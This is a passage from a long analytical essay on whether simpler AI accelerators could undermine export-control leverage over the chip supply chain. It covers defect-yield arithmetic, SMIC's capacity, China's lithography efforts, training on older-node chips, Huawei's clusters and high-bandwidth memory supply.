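The companies that fell behind are at least as informative as the four that remain. Export controls did not hold back Intel or GlobalFoundries. Intel has made chips since 1968 and could buy any machine it wanted, yet it reached this level three years after TSMC. GlobalFoundries, which made some of the early bitcoin chips, stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 because of the cost.

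### Why large chips fail more often

A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a chip. Engineers describe how clean a process is by its defect density, D, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a chip of area A, the simplest estimate of the yield is:

Y = exp(−D × A)

D × A is the average number of defects per chip, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none if defects fall at random. At the same defect density, a larger chip is less likely to be free of defects.

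A mining chip might measure 56 square millimetres and an accelerator 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

| | Mining chip | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that fit on a wafer | about 1,170 | about 64 |
| Yield at 0.1 defects per square centimetre | exp(−0.056) ≈ 95% | exp(−0.8) ≈ 45% |
| Good chips per wafer | about 1,110 | about 29 |
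| Yield at 0.5 defects per square centimetre | exp(−0.28) ≈ 76% | exp(−4) ≈ 2% |
| Good chips per wafer | about 890 | about 1 |

If both companies moved to the dirtier factory, the miner would lose a fifth of its chips and the accelerator company would lose nearly all of them. Avalon's first bitcoin chip, at 16 square millimetres, would have yielded 92 percent even there. Real defects tend to cluster, so the formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large chips. One common correction raises the accelerator's yield in the dirtier factory from 2 percent to about 8 percent, which is still very low.

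The formula also explains why multiple patterning lowers accelerator yields so much. If a DUV process needs 30 more passes than an EUV process, and each pass adds 0.01 defects per square centimetre, the defect density rises by 0.3. This would cut the mining chip's yield by about 15 percent and the accelerator's by about 90 percent.

### What spare parts are worth

A single defect need not ruin a chip made of many identical units, because the maker can include spare units and switch off any that fail. Nvidia builds the H100 GPU with 144 cores but sells it with 132 working, so a chip with 12 defective cores can still be sold as an H100.

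Spares can't cover the parts that appear only once, such as controllers and many of the circuits at the edge of the chip. If there are enough spares for everything else, A in the formula shrinks to the area that has no spares. In Google's first TPU, data buffers and arithmetic circuits took up 67 percent of the area, and both are the sort of circuit that designers can build with spares. An 800 square millimetre chip with similar proportions would do far better than one without spares:

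| Share of the area that spares cover | Yield at 0.1 defects per square centimetre | Yield at 0.5 | Advantage of the cleaner factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2% | about 25 times |
| Two-thirds | 77% | 26% | about 3 times |
| Nine-tenths | 92% | 67% | about 1.4 times |

Even at the higher defect density, the part of the chip that spares cover would have fewer than three defects on average, so 12 spare cores out of 144 would almost always be enough.

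Regular chips therefore have an advantage in fabrication, which grows as factories get dirtier. When spares cover two-thirds of the chip's area, they raise the yield less than twofold in the cleaner factory and about 14-fold in the dirtier one. This is probably the best support from manufacturing for the argument that simple AI chips undermine control of the supply chain.

Spare cores give a newcomer with a simple design no advantage over Nvidia, because GPUs also consist of many identical cores. Designs with a few very large units need spares inside each unit. Ironwood has only four matrix units, and switching one off would reduce its matrix speed by a quarter, so it has spare cells instead. Spares also don't make transistors smaller or more efficient, and they don't help when a misaligned layer spoils every core.

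Chipmakers can also split the accelerator into smaller pieces. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 37 percent of 200 square millimetre pieces would work. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes joining smaller pieces with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields. Those companies would then need advanced packaging as well as logic fabrication.

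### What a good designer still lacks

Nvidia, Google and Apple design some of the best chips in the world but own no advanced factory. Huawei also relied on an outside manufacturer, TSMC, and lost access to it. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (IFP, 2025), from a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls, notes that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processors made by TSMC, from stock Huawei had built up before export controls tightened. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the economist Liu Gang as saying that China has made significant progress in high-end design but still lags in advanced manufacturing.

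Money is part of the difference. An advanced plant costs up to $20 billion, about 40 times as much as designing an AI chip. Plants for older processes are cheaper but still cost far more than a small team could afford. *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026*, a post on Enki AI's company blog, lists a $2.35 billion plant in Shenzhen for 28 nm and older processes, with a planned output of 40,000 wafers a month. According to TrendForce, SMIC's co-chief executive said the company spent $8.1 billion on plant and equipment in 2025. That is about as much as SMIC's revenue in 2024. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122 billion.

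Even a well-funded new chipmaker needs years to start producing advanced chips. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, has government funding, a process developed with IBM and access to ASML's machines, but it did not plan to start volume production at 2 nm until 2027.

Much of a foundry's knowledge is tacit, meaning its engineers learned it by doing the work and could not fully write it down. In 2021, CSET asked seven industry experts what held back China's chipmaking equipment industry. According to the AI Futures Project, they rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. SMIC's rise supports their view. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him, and the AI Futures Project credits them with making SMIC a global player.

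A factory also depends on its suppliers after it opens. Lithography machines need regular servicing and spare parts, usually from the company that built them, so a government can slowly degrade a factory by stopping maintenance visits. Materials run out much sooner. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for the two main kinds of DUV light and have barely started developing one for EUV. Even if they built an EUV machine now, they would have to buy the photoresist, probably from Japan.

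### Who makes the tools

Five companies sell most of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron make most of the deposition and etching machines, and KLA specialises in inspection. Tokyo Electron also dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it.

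Chinese companies have made progress with some of these tools. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, is now one of the ten largest equipment makers by revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. The memory maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that YMTC is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools.

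ASML had 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV lithography machines in 2024, and Nikon had the rest. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply-chain executive who works with large Chinese chipmakers called local lithography tools "still a blank spot". SMEE, China's established lithography company, mainly sells machines for the oldest and least demanding layers, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* puts its share of even that market at 4 percent.

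### SMIC's process, yields and capacity

SMIC made its 7 nm chips with DUV machines that China had bought from ASML before the restrictions took effect, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone whose processor was made on SMIC's newer N+3 process, an improved version of its 7 nm technology that does not use EUV. The chip was denser than its predecessors but clearly less dense than 5 nm chips from TSMC and Samsung. A phone processor is much smaller than an accelerator, so SMIC could make one at an acceptable cost even with a defect density that would ruin an 800 square millimetre chip.

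SMIC does not publish its yields. The best-known figures, analysts' estimates that IFP collected in October 2025, are 5 to 20 percent for Huawei's Ascend AI chips and 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell. If these were plain 800 square millimetre chips without spare circuits, the yield formula would imply 0.20 to 0.37 defects per square centimetre for SMIC and 0.03 to 0.06 for TSMC. A 56 square millimetre mining chip would then yield 81 to 89 percent at SMIC and 96 to 98 percent at TSMC. A bitcoin miner could easily tolerate that gap, while an accelerator company at SMIC would need about five times as many wafers for the same number of chips.

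The figures for SMIC's newest process, at 5 nm, are even less reliable. The technology site Wccftech reported that one leaker put the yield at 60 to 70 percent and a second dismissed this as a rumour. The second leaker had earlier said that making 5 nm chips with DUV would cost about 50 percent more. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that SMIC did not seem to have reached a workable yield at 5 nm.

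SMIC reported a total capacity of about 1.1 million 20-centimetre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon. That equals about 490,000 of the 30-centimetre wafers used for advanced chips, but most of the capacity is for older processes. Unnamed sources told Nikkei that China as a whole made fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). That would be at most about 4 percent of SMIC's total capacity.

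The same sources said that China wanted to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030, with Hua Hong, a smaller Chinese foundry, sharing the work. According to TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times had reported in August 2025 a plan to double SMIC's 7 nm capacity in 2026. These are targets, and IFP estimated that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced logic, or 170 to 180 times after adjusting for yield.

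### China's own lithography machines

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so China is trying to build one. In late 2025, Reuters reported that a state-backed project had finished a prototype early that year. People familiar with the project said the prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. TrendForce (2025), citing the same report, says former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the design while working under false names, and a recruitment drive offered foreign-trained experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. The team reportedly took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand.

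Chinese companies have been more optimistic than outside experts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes an EUV light source from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex. The company says that 90 percent of the light source's components are Chinese and that it will be ready for commercial use in three to five years. Its reported performance is far below what a factory needs, and a light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Huawei is more cautious, although it has an incentive to promote Chinese technology. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in October that China still relied on DUV.

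The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China could reach 5 nm production with its own EUV machines. ASML and its partners took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. If China also takes 23 years, it will get there in 2038 counting from 2015, when it made EUV a national goal, or in 2044 counting from 2021, when serious work seems to have begun. A second estimate starts from China's 2025 prototype, which resembles the demonstration tools that ASML built between 2006 and 2008. Those tools came 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production, which points to 2037 to 2039 for China.

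One company's history is weak evidence, and China has some advantages ASML lacked. It knows which approach worked, so it can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light from xenon. It has state funding and a guaranteed market, and AI can now help run simulations and write the millions of lines of code an EUV machine needs. But its suppliers of mirrors, lasers and materials are much weaker than ASML's were, and engineers still have to test a machine on real wafers for years.

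These advantages probably justify a date somewhat earlier than the late 2030s. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Mass production could still come much later, since ASML's own machines spent about 13 years at that stage. Analysts at the bank UBS think China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade.

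Other ways around EUV are less promising for now. In 2025, the city of Hangzhou announced a machine that draws circuits directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons, so it needs neither EUV light nor a mask. It can draw very fine lines, but CSIS points out that it works point by point and is far too slow for mass production. It could be useful for prototypes and for making masks. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, but the project is still at an early stage.

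A Chinese immersion DUV machine is much closer, and it would let SMIC make more 7 nm chips without buying from ASML. Citing a single unnamed source, Potkin reported for Reuters in July 2026 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*) that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun producing such machines, but that they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with deliveries to SMIC and other large chipmakers.

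UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years. The AI Futures Project gives a later estimate, 2032 to 2038, partly because it requires machines good enough for large-scale 7 nm production. It also treats the use of Chinese machines in working factories as better evidence than any announcement. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid these machines. In 2023, one executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch one on in its factory. Huawei now funds the machine makers and presses chipmakers to test their products, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). SMIC is testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, a company whose engineers have since joined Aishengna's effort.

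The Yuliangsheng machine uses lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics and says it sells lithography optics to no one else. If that is right, the lens supply is uncertain, and China would have to learn to make its own lenses before it could build the machines in large numbers. The planned output is also small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and its own industry would take nine years to build that many at 20 a year.

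## Whether older factories could make enough computing power

Few factories can make 7 nm chips, but many can make 28 nm or 14 nm chips. If accelerators are simple, someone could design one for an older factory and build more of them to make up for their lower speed. This is the strongest form of the argument that simple chips undermine control of the supply chain, because it avoids the production step with the fewest suppliers. Whether it works depends mostly on how much computing power the owner needs.

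### When old silicon wins

In *Moonwalk*, subtitled "accelerators will use old silicon", Khazraee and colleagues found that custom chips beat GPUs by so much that designers could give up some of that advantage and use older manufacturing processes to save on masks. For the same deep-learning work, their 28 nm servers cost about 1/400 as much over their lifetime as servers full of Nvidia's K20X GPUs.

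| Node | Server power per trillion operations per second | Lifetime cost per trillion operations per second | One-off design cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 19.6 W | $100 | $3.3 million |
| 28 nm | 7.4 W | $44 | $4.3 million |
| 16 nm | 2.7 W | $18 | $8.6 million |

Moving from 28 nm to 16 nm adds about $4.3 million to the design cost and saves $26.50 for each trillion operations per second that the company needs. The two balance at:

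$4,315,000 ÷ $26.50 ≈ 163,000 trillion operations per second

That is roughly the peak speed of 160 H100s, the Nvidia GPUs from 2022 that analysts use as a standard unit of AI computing power. A company that needs less than this should stay at 28 nm, but leading AI companies need far more. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, count 200,000 H100s and similar chips in Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025.

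The same calculation shows roughly when a leading-edge chip is worth designing. If it costs $500 million more to design than a 16 nm chip but cuts the lifetime cost per trillion operations per second from $18 to $3, it breaks even at about 33 million trillion operations per second, equivalent to 33,000 H100s. Many companies and universities need less computing power than that, so older chips can still make sense for them.

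These calculations assume that the buyer can choose between older and leading-edge chips. A country that cannot get leading-edge chips has only older ones to use, so it needs to know whether it can build and power enough of them.

### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips follows from the size of the job:

chips = operations ÷ (speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. At 40 percent utilisation, a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, such as the H100, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 10²⁶ operations that must finish in that time needs about 29,000 of these chips. If the chips have a peak speed of 1.2 × 10¹⁴, about eight times slower, the run needs about 240,000.

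The slower chip is roughly equivalent to Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which TSMC made on its 12 nm process, a refinement of its 16 nm process. The table compares it with three later Nvidia GPUs by published speed for 16-bit arithmetic and rated power.

| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4 nm class | 4 nm class |
| Trillion operations per second | 120 | 312 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
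| Power per chip | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Chips for the run | 241,000 | 93,000 | 29,000 | 13,000 |
| Power for the whole site | 145 MW | 74 MW | 41 MW | 26 MW |
| Electricity for 100 days | $28 million | $14 million | $8 million | $5 million |
| Logic wafers, if every chip worked | 3,800 | 1,450 | 450 | 400 |

Site power is double the chips' own power, to cover servers, networking and cooling. Colossus supports that ratio, since it drew about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1,500 watts for each 700-watt GPU. The electricity price is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

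Older factories do better on these numbers than one might expect. A plant making 40,000 wafers a month, the planned output of SMIC's Shenzhen plant for older chips, would process 3,800 wafers in three days. At the 2016 price of $11,100 for a 16 nm wafer, they would cost about $42 million. Faulty chips would increase both the time and the cost, and every chip also needs its own high-bandwidth memory, which is much scarcer than wafers. The site would draw less power than the 170 MW that computing equipment already uses at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

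In 2020, CSET estimated that using older AI chips made overall costs and slowdowns at least ten times greater, and concluded that working at the frontier without state-of-the-art chips was "virtually impossible". The estimate has held up fairly well, since a run on V100s takes about 19 times as many chips as one on B200s and nearly six times as much electricity. But the conclusion was too strong, at least for a single run, because an extra $23 million for electricity would not stop a government or a large company.

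A 28 nm chip would be less efficient. In the *Moonwalk* designs, 28 nm servers used 2.7 times as much power as 16 nm servers for the same work, partly because the older chip needed a higher voltage to respond as quickly. If the same ratio applied to the V100, the site would need about 400 MW. Such a site could still be built, but it would be larger than Colossus was in early 2025 and would do the work of 13,000 B200s.

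A designer starting today could improve on the V100. The H100 has nearly four times as many transistors in the same area but runs about eight times as fast. Density therefore accounts for about two of the three doublings in speed, and better design and a bigger power budget account for the third. A new 16 nm chip that used those design improvements, such as training in 8-bit numbers, might do the same work with perhaps half as many chips as the V100.

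Larger clusters, however, lose more time to failures. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶然, 2026) reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 stopped 419 times in 54 days on 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 29,000 would stop about 14 times a day and one of 241,000 about 115 times, or once every 12 minutes. If each recovery took five minutes, the smaller cluster would lose 5 percent of its time and the larger one 40 percent. Operators can reduce these losses with spare chips and faster recovery, as Google does. But utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows, so the formula favours slow chips by assuming 40 percent utilisation for every cluster.

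### Training runs smaller than outsiders thought

The number of chips needed rises in proportion to the size of the run. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 2.4 million V100s and about 1.4 gigawatts, more than older factories could reasonably support. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 24,000 V100s. Summit, the US government supercomputer that was the world's fastest in 2019, had 27,648 and could have finished such a run in about 87 days at 40 percent utilisation.

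Recent evidence puts many leading models at the lower end of this range. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's remark that many models used "considerably less", and notes that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶.

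backslashN warned that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, and called this bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. The same trend greatly helps the old-factory strategy, because older factories would not need to make as much computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wants regulators to lower the threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

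However, the final training run uses only part of the computing power needed to develop a model. Researchers also run many experiments to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country with old chips could copy published methods and train a model like last year's best, but it would have trouble finding the next improvement as quickly as a laboratory that can run ten times as many experiments.

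### Inference needs chips every day

A company trains a model once but runs it for as long as people use it. Language models handle text in tokens, which average a little less than a word. For each token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight it uses. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token and a billion people each get through 10,000 tokens a day:

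10⁹ people × 10⁴ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ operations = 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day

The cluster in the training example does 10²⁴ operations a day, so this service would need two such clusters running all year. That would take about 480,000 V100s, drawing 290 MW and using $200 million of electricity a year, or 26,000 B200s, drawing 51 MW and using $36 million. The inputs are illustrative, and software agents that work for hours can use far more than 10,000 tokens a day.

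Inference suits old chips in one respect. Each copy of a model works independently, so a company can spread the copies over many sites, as bitcoin miners do with their machines. But slower chips make each copy answer more slowly, which is why *Moonwalk* covers no deep learning chips made on processes older than 40 nm.

Counting operations also understates the gap. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's index for agents also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which have improved a great deal in newer accelerators. An older chip that is eight times slower by operation count may therefore be even further behind at running agents.

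### Huawei's clusters

Huawei has gone furthest in making up for weaker chips by wiring many more of them into one system. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips across 16 racks, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack, and 陶然 reports that customers have more than 750 of these systems in commercial use. Liao argues in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that these connections matter more to Huawei's strategy than the speed of any single chip.

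The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link 8,192 chips. Huawei showed a 1,024-chip version at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2026. Dividing the full system's totals by the speeds of Nvidia's chips shows how many of them would match it:

| To match 8,192 Ascend 950s | Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| In 4-bit arithmetic | about 1,210 chips | about 470 chips |
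| In memory bandwidth | about 4,100 chips | about 1,490 chips |

The second row uses the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory. Huawei's system looks much better on memory speed, which often limits how fast chips can run inference.

Huawei's network also has limits. In an Nvidia rack, every GPU can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group and eight groups to a system. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but messages between distant chips share links that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks the design could suit models made of many specialised parts if Huawei's software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

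Huawei's data centre at Horinger provides the clearest evidence on power. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s on 170 MW, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Colossus used 1.5 kilowatts per H100. The real gap is wider, because the Horinger figure covers only the computing equipment.

A planned building there looks less energy-efficient. Epoch AI expects it to hold about 76,000 Ascend 950s, which would provide the equivalent of 37,000 H100s and add 135 MW of power demand, or about 3.6 kW per H100 equivalent. About 16,000 B200s could do the same arithmetic on 33 MW, including cooling. One likely reason the planned building looks worse is that TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's previous chip, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

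Huawei's clusters show that a company can make up for slower chips by using more of them and more electricity. They are weaker evidence that 14 nm or 28 nm factories could make enough computing power, because Huawei makes the Ascend 950 on SMIC's best process, which is between 7 nm and 5 nm. China has far more capacity at older nodes, and Huawei has good reason to use it. It chose a scarce process with poor yields instead, which suggests that its engineers did not think older chips would be good enough.

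Chinese companies have still achieved a lot by using large numbers of chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether this is technically plausible, and a rough calculation is consistent with the claim. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, half as many as an H100, the cluster would complete 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. That is about the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. Actual utilisation may be lower, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

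### Bonding memory to 14 nm logic

Another proposal is to get more work out of each chip that older factories make. In late 2025, Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, argued that 14 nm logic bonded to stacked memory could rival Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs. The method, called hybrid bonding, fuses the copper contacts of a memory chip directly to those of a logic chip. Data then travels a few thousandths of a millimetre instead of several millimetres, over many more connections, so it arrives faster and takes less energy to move.

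Whether a chip from an older factory could match a faster chip depends on what limits the faster one. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. When it generates text for one person, it must read every weight it uses again for each token. At one byte and two operations per weight, it does at most 6.7 trillion operations per second, less than 1 percent of its peak. A 14 nm chip with a peak of 120 trillion operations per second would be about 18 times as fast if it never had to wait for data.

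But companies rarely run an H100 for one person at a time. They process many users' requests together, so each weight the chip reads serves all of them. With about 18 users, the H100 matches the 14 nm chip, and with more it outperforms it. The 14 nm chip would also need to read about 60 trillion bytes per second from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy for a single user, nearly three times the memory speed of Nvidia's Rubin.

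Training leaves less room for this kind of gain. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak still does 400 trillion operations per second, more than three times what the 14 nm chip could do with perfect memory. Bonding shortens the path to the data but does not make the multiplications themselves more efficient. So Wei's claim is plausible for answering a few users at a time quickly, but much less so for training.

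Engineers have shown that memory can be bonded to logic made on older processes. In 2022, a team from Alibaba described a chip that joined 25 nm memory to 55 nm logic for recommending products to shoppers. That falls far short of showing that a 14 nm accelerator can keep up with a 4 nm GPU on a large language model. In July 2026, *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) still described 3D memory as a bet by Chinese companies. Their rivals can stack chips too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic on a 1.6 nm-class process in 2028, two years before Huawei's first AI chip with stacked logic.

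### Whether a country could absorb the cost

In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025), an electrical engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that China could make enough computing power in older factories and that advanced chips only make AI cheaper. Better software reduces the number of chips a developer needs, and chips are only part of the cost of an AI system. China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, and many uses, such as face recognition and logistics, run well on chips that China can already make. Kumar also expects China to accept higher costs for military and strategic systems.

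Most of this argument holds up for a single training run or a modest service, but two parts are weaker. Better software helps companies with advanced chips just as much, so it lowers the cost of a given model without helping companies with older chips catch up. Kumar also saw signs that the benefits of state-of-the-art models were levelling off, but the models released in the following year did not support this.

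Those who doubt the strategy point to total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, its output would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000, or less than 4 percent as much. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, while China's own demand keeps growing. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov 2026) reports that Huawei already cannot meet that demand and has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

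The same arithmetic shows what older factories could add:

| Using V100-class 12 nm chips | To match Huawei's 2026 output | To match Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7.3 million | 190 million |
| Logic wafers per month, if every chip worked | 9,500 | 250,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 4.4 GW | 115 GW |

A large country could supply the wafers and electricity for the first column. The second would take about half as many wafers as SMIC makes at all its nodes, and about a tenth of the electricity China generates. B200s would need roughly 20 GW for the same work. Even the first column leaves out the memory for 7.3 million chips, and memory now limits Huawei's production more than logic does.

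## High-bandwidth memory, packaging, and chips that do without them

Memory limits Huawei's output because every accelerator needs a lot of it, and the best accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A logic chip with a simpler design needs just as much memory. If only a few companies can make HBM and join it to a processor, governments could still control AI hardware even if many parties could design and fabricate the logic. So it matters whether accelerators can work without HBM and advanced packaging, which a few companies have tried to show.

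### Why arithmetic units wait for data

A language model answers a question in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the question together, so the chip can use each weight it reads from memory for the whole question. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, each depending on the one before, and the chip rereads the weights for every token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory.

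This sets a ceiling on how fast a chip can answer one person:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, delivers up to about 1.2 terabytes per second, so eight stacks deliver 9,600 gigabytes:

9,600 ÷ 70 ≈ 137 tokens per second

Ordinary server memory is much slower. A module of DDR5, the current standard, delivers 51 gigabytes per second. A server processor with 12 modules gets about 610, which is enough for fewer than nine tokens per second. An AI agent that writes 50,000 tokens while working on a problem would need about six minutes with the HBM and more than an hour and a half with the DDR5.

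The arithmetic could go far faster. At two operations per weight, Nvidia's B200 could do the calculations for about 16,000 tokens per second, so a single user would leave it almost idle.

Serving many users at once closes some of the gap, but the chip must also store and reread each user's intermediate results, called the KV cache. If each cache takes two gigabytes and the eight stacks hold 192 gigabytes, the chip has room for the model and 61 users' caches. It reads all 192 gigabytes for each round of tokens, so it completes 50 rounds per second, or about 3,000 tokens per second in total. That is still less than a fifth of what its arithmetic units could produce.

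Software can raise the ceiling. A small model can draft words, as one did on Rubin in the comparison with Jalapeño, so that the large model can check several of them in one pass through its weights. Models made of many specialised parts read only a few for each token, although all the parts must stay in memory. These techniques work on most makers' chips, so they do little to reduce the advantage of faster memory.

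Adding arithmetic to a chip is easier than adding memory bandwidth. In a conventional package, data enters the chip through its edges. Epoch AI explains that doubling a chip's width and height quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edges. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, so a newcomer who can fit many copies of a matrix unit on a chip still has to supply them with data fast enough.

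### How makers build a stack

HBM is fast mostly because it has so many wires. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, each carrying up to 9.8 billion bits per second:

1,024 × 9.8 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,254 gigabytes per second

A DDR5 module has only 64 data connections, each about two-thirds as fast. HBM4, which arrived in 2026, doubles the number of connections in HBM from 1,024 to 2,048.

High-bandwidth memory stores data in ordinary DRAM, the type of memory in every computer, which holds each bit as a tiny electric charge. To stack DRAM chips, the maker etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper, forming vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The maker then glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds away its back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs, and the lower ends of the wires are exposed. A saw or laser cuts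 the wafer into chips, and the maker stacks them on a base chip that handles traffic between the stack and the accelerator. Thousands of tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next.

Each layer adds a chance of failure. A chip can crack during thinning, a bump can miss its target, or heat can warp the stack. If each layer survives with probability p, a stack of n layers survives with probability pⁿ:

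| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

Makers test the chips before stacking them and remove many bad ones, but a fault in the last layer still wastes all the good chips below it. HBM has become more expensive partly for this reason. According to Ma and Patterson, its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. Prices of all memory then surged in 2026.

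HBM4 also makes memory depend more on advanced logic factories. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes base chips that makers customise for each accelerator, which turns memory companies into design partners. Samsung makes its HBM4 base chip on its own 4 nm logic process, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. A company that learned only to stack DRAM would still need a good logic foundry to match Samsung.

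### Three suppliers and a fourth at the door

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States sell nearly all the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). Most of that revenue still came from HBM3E.

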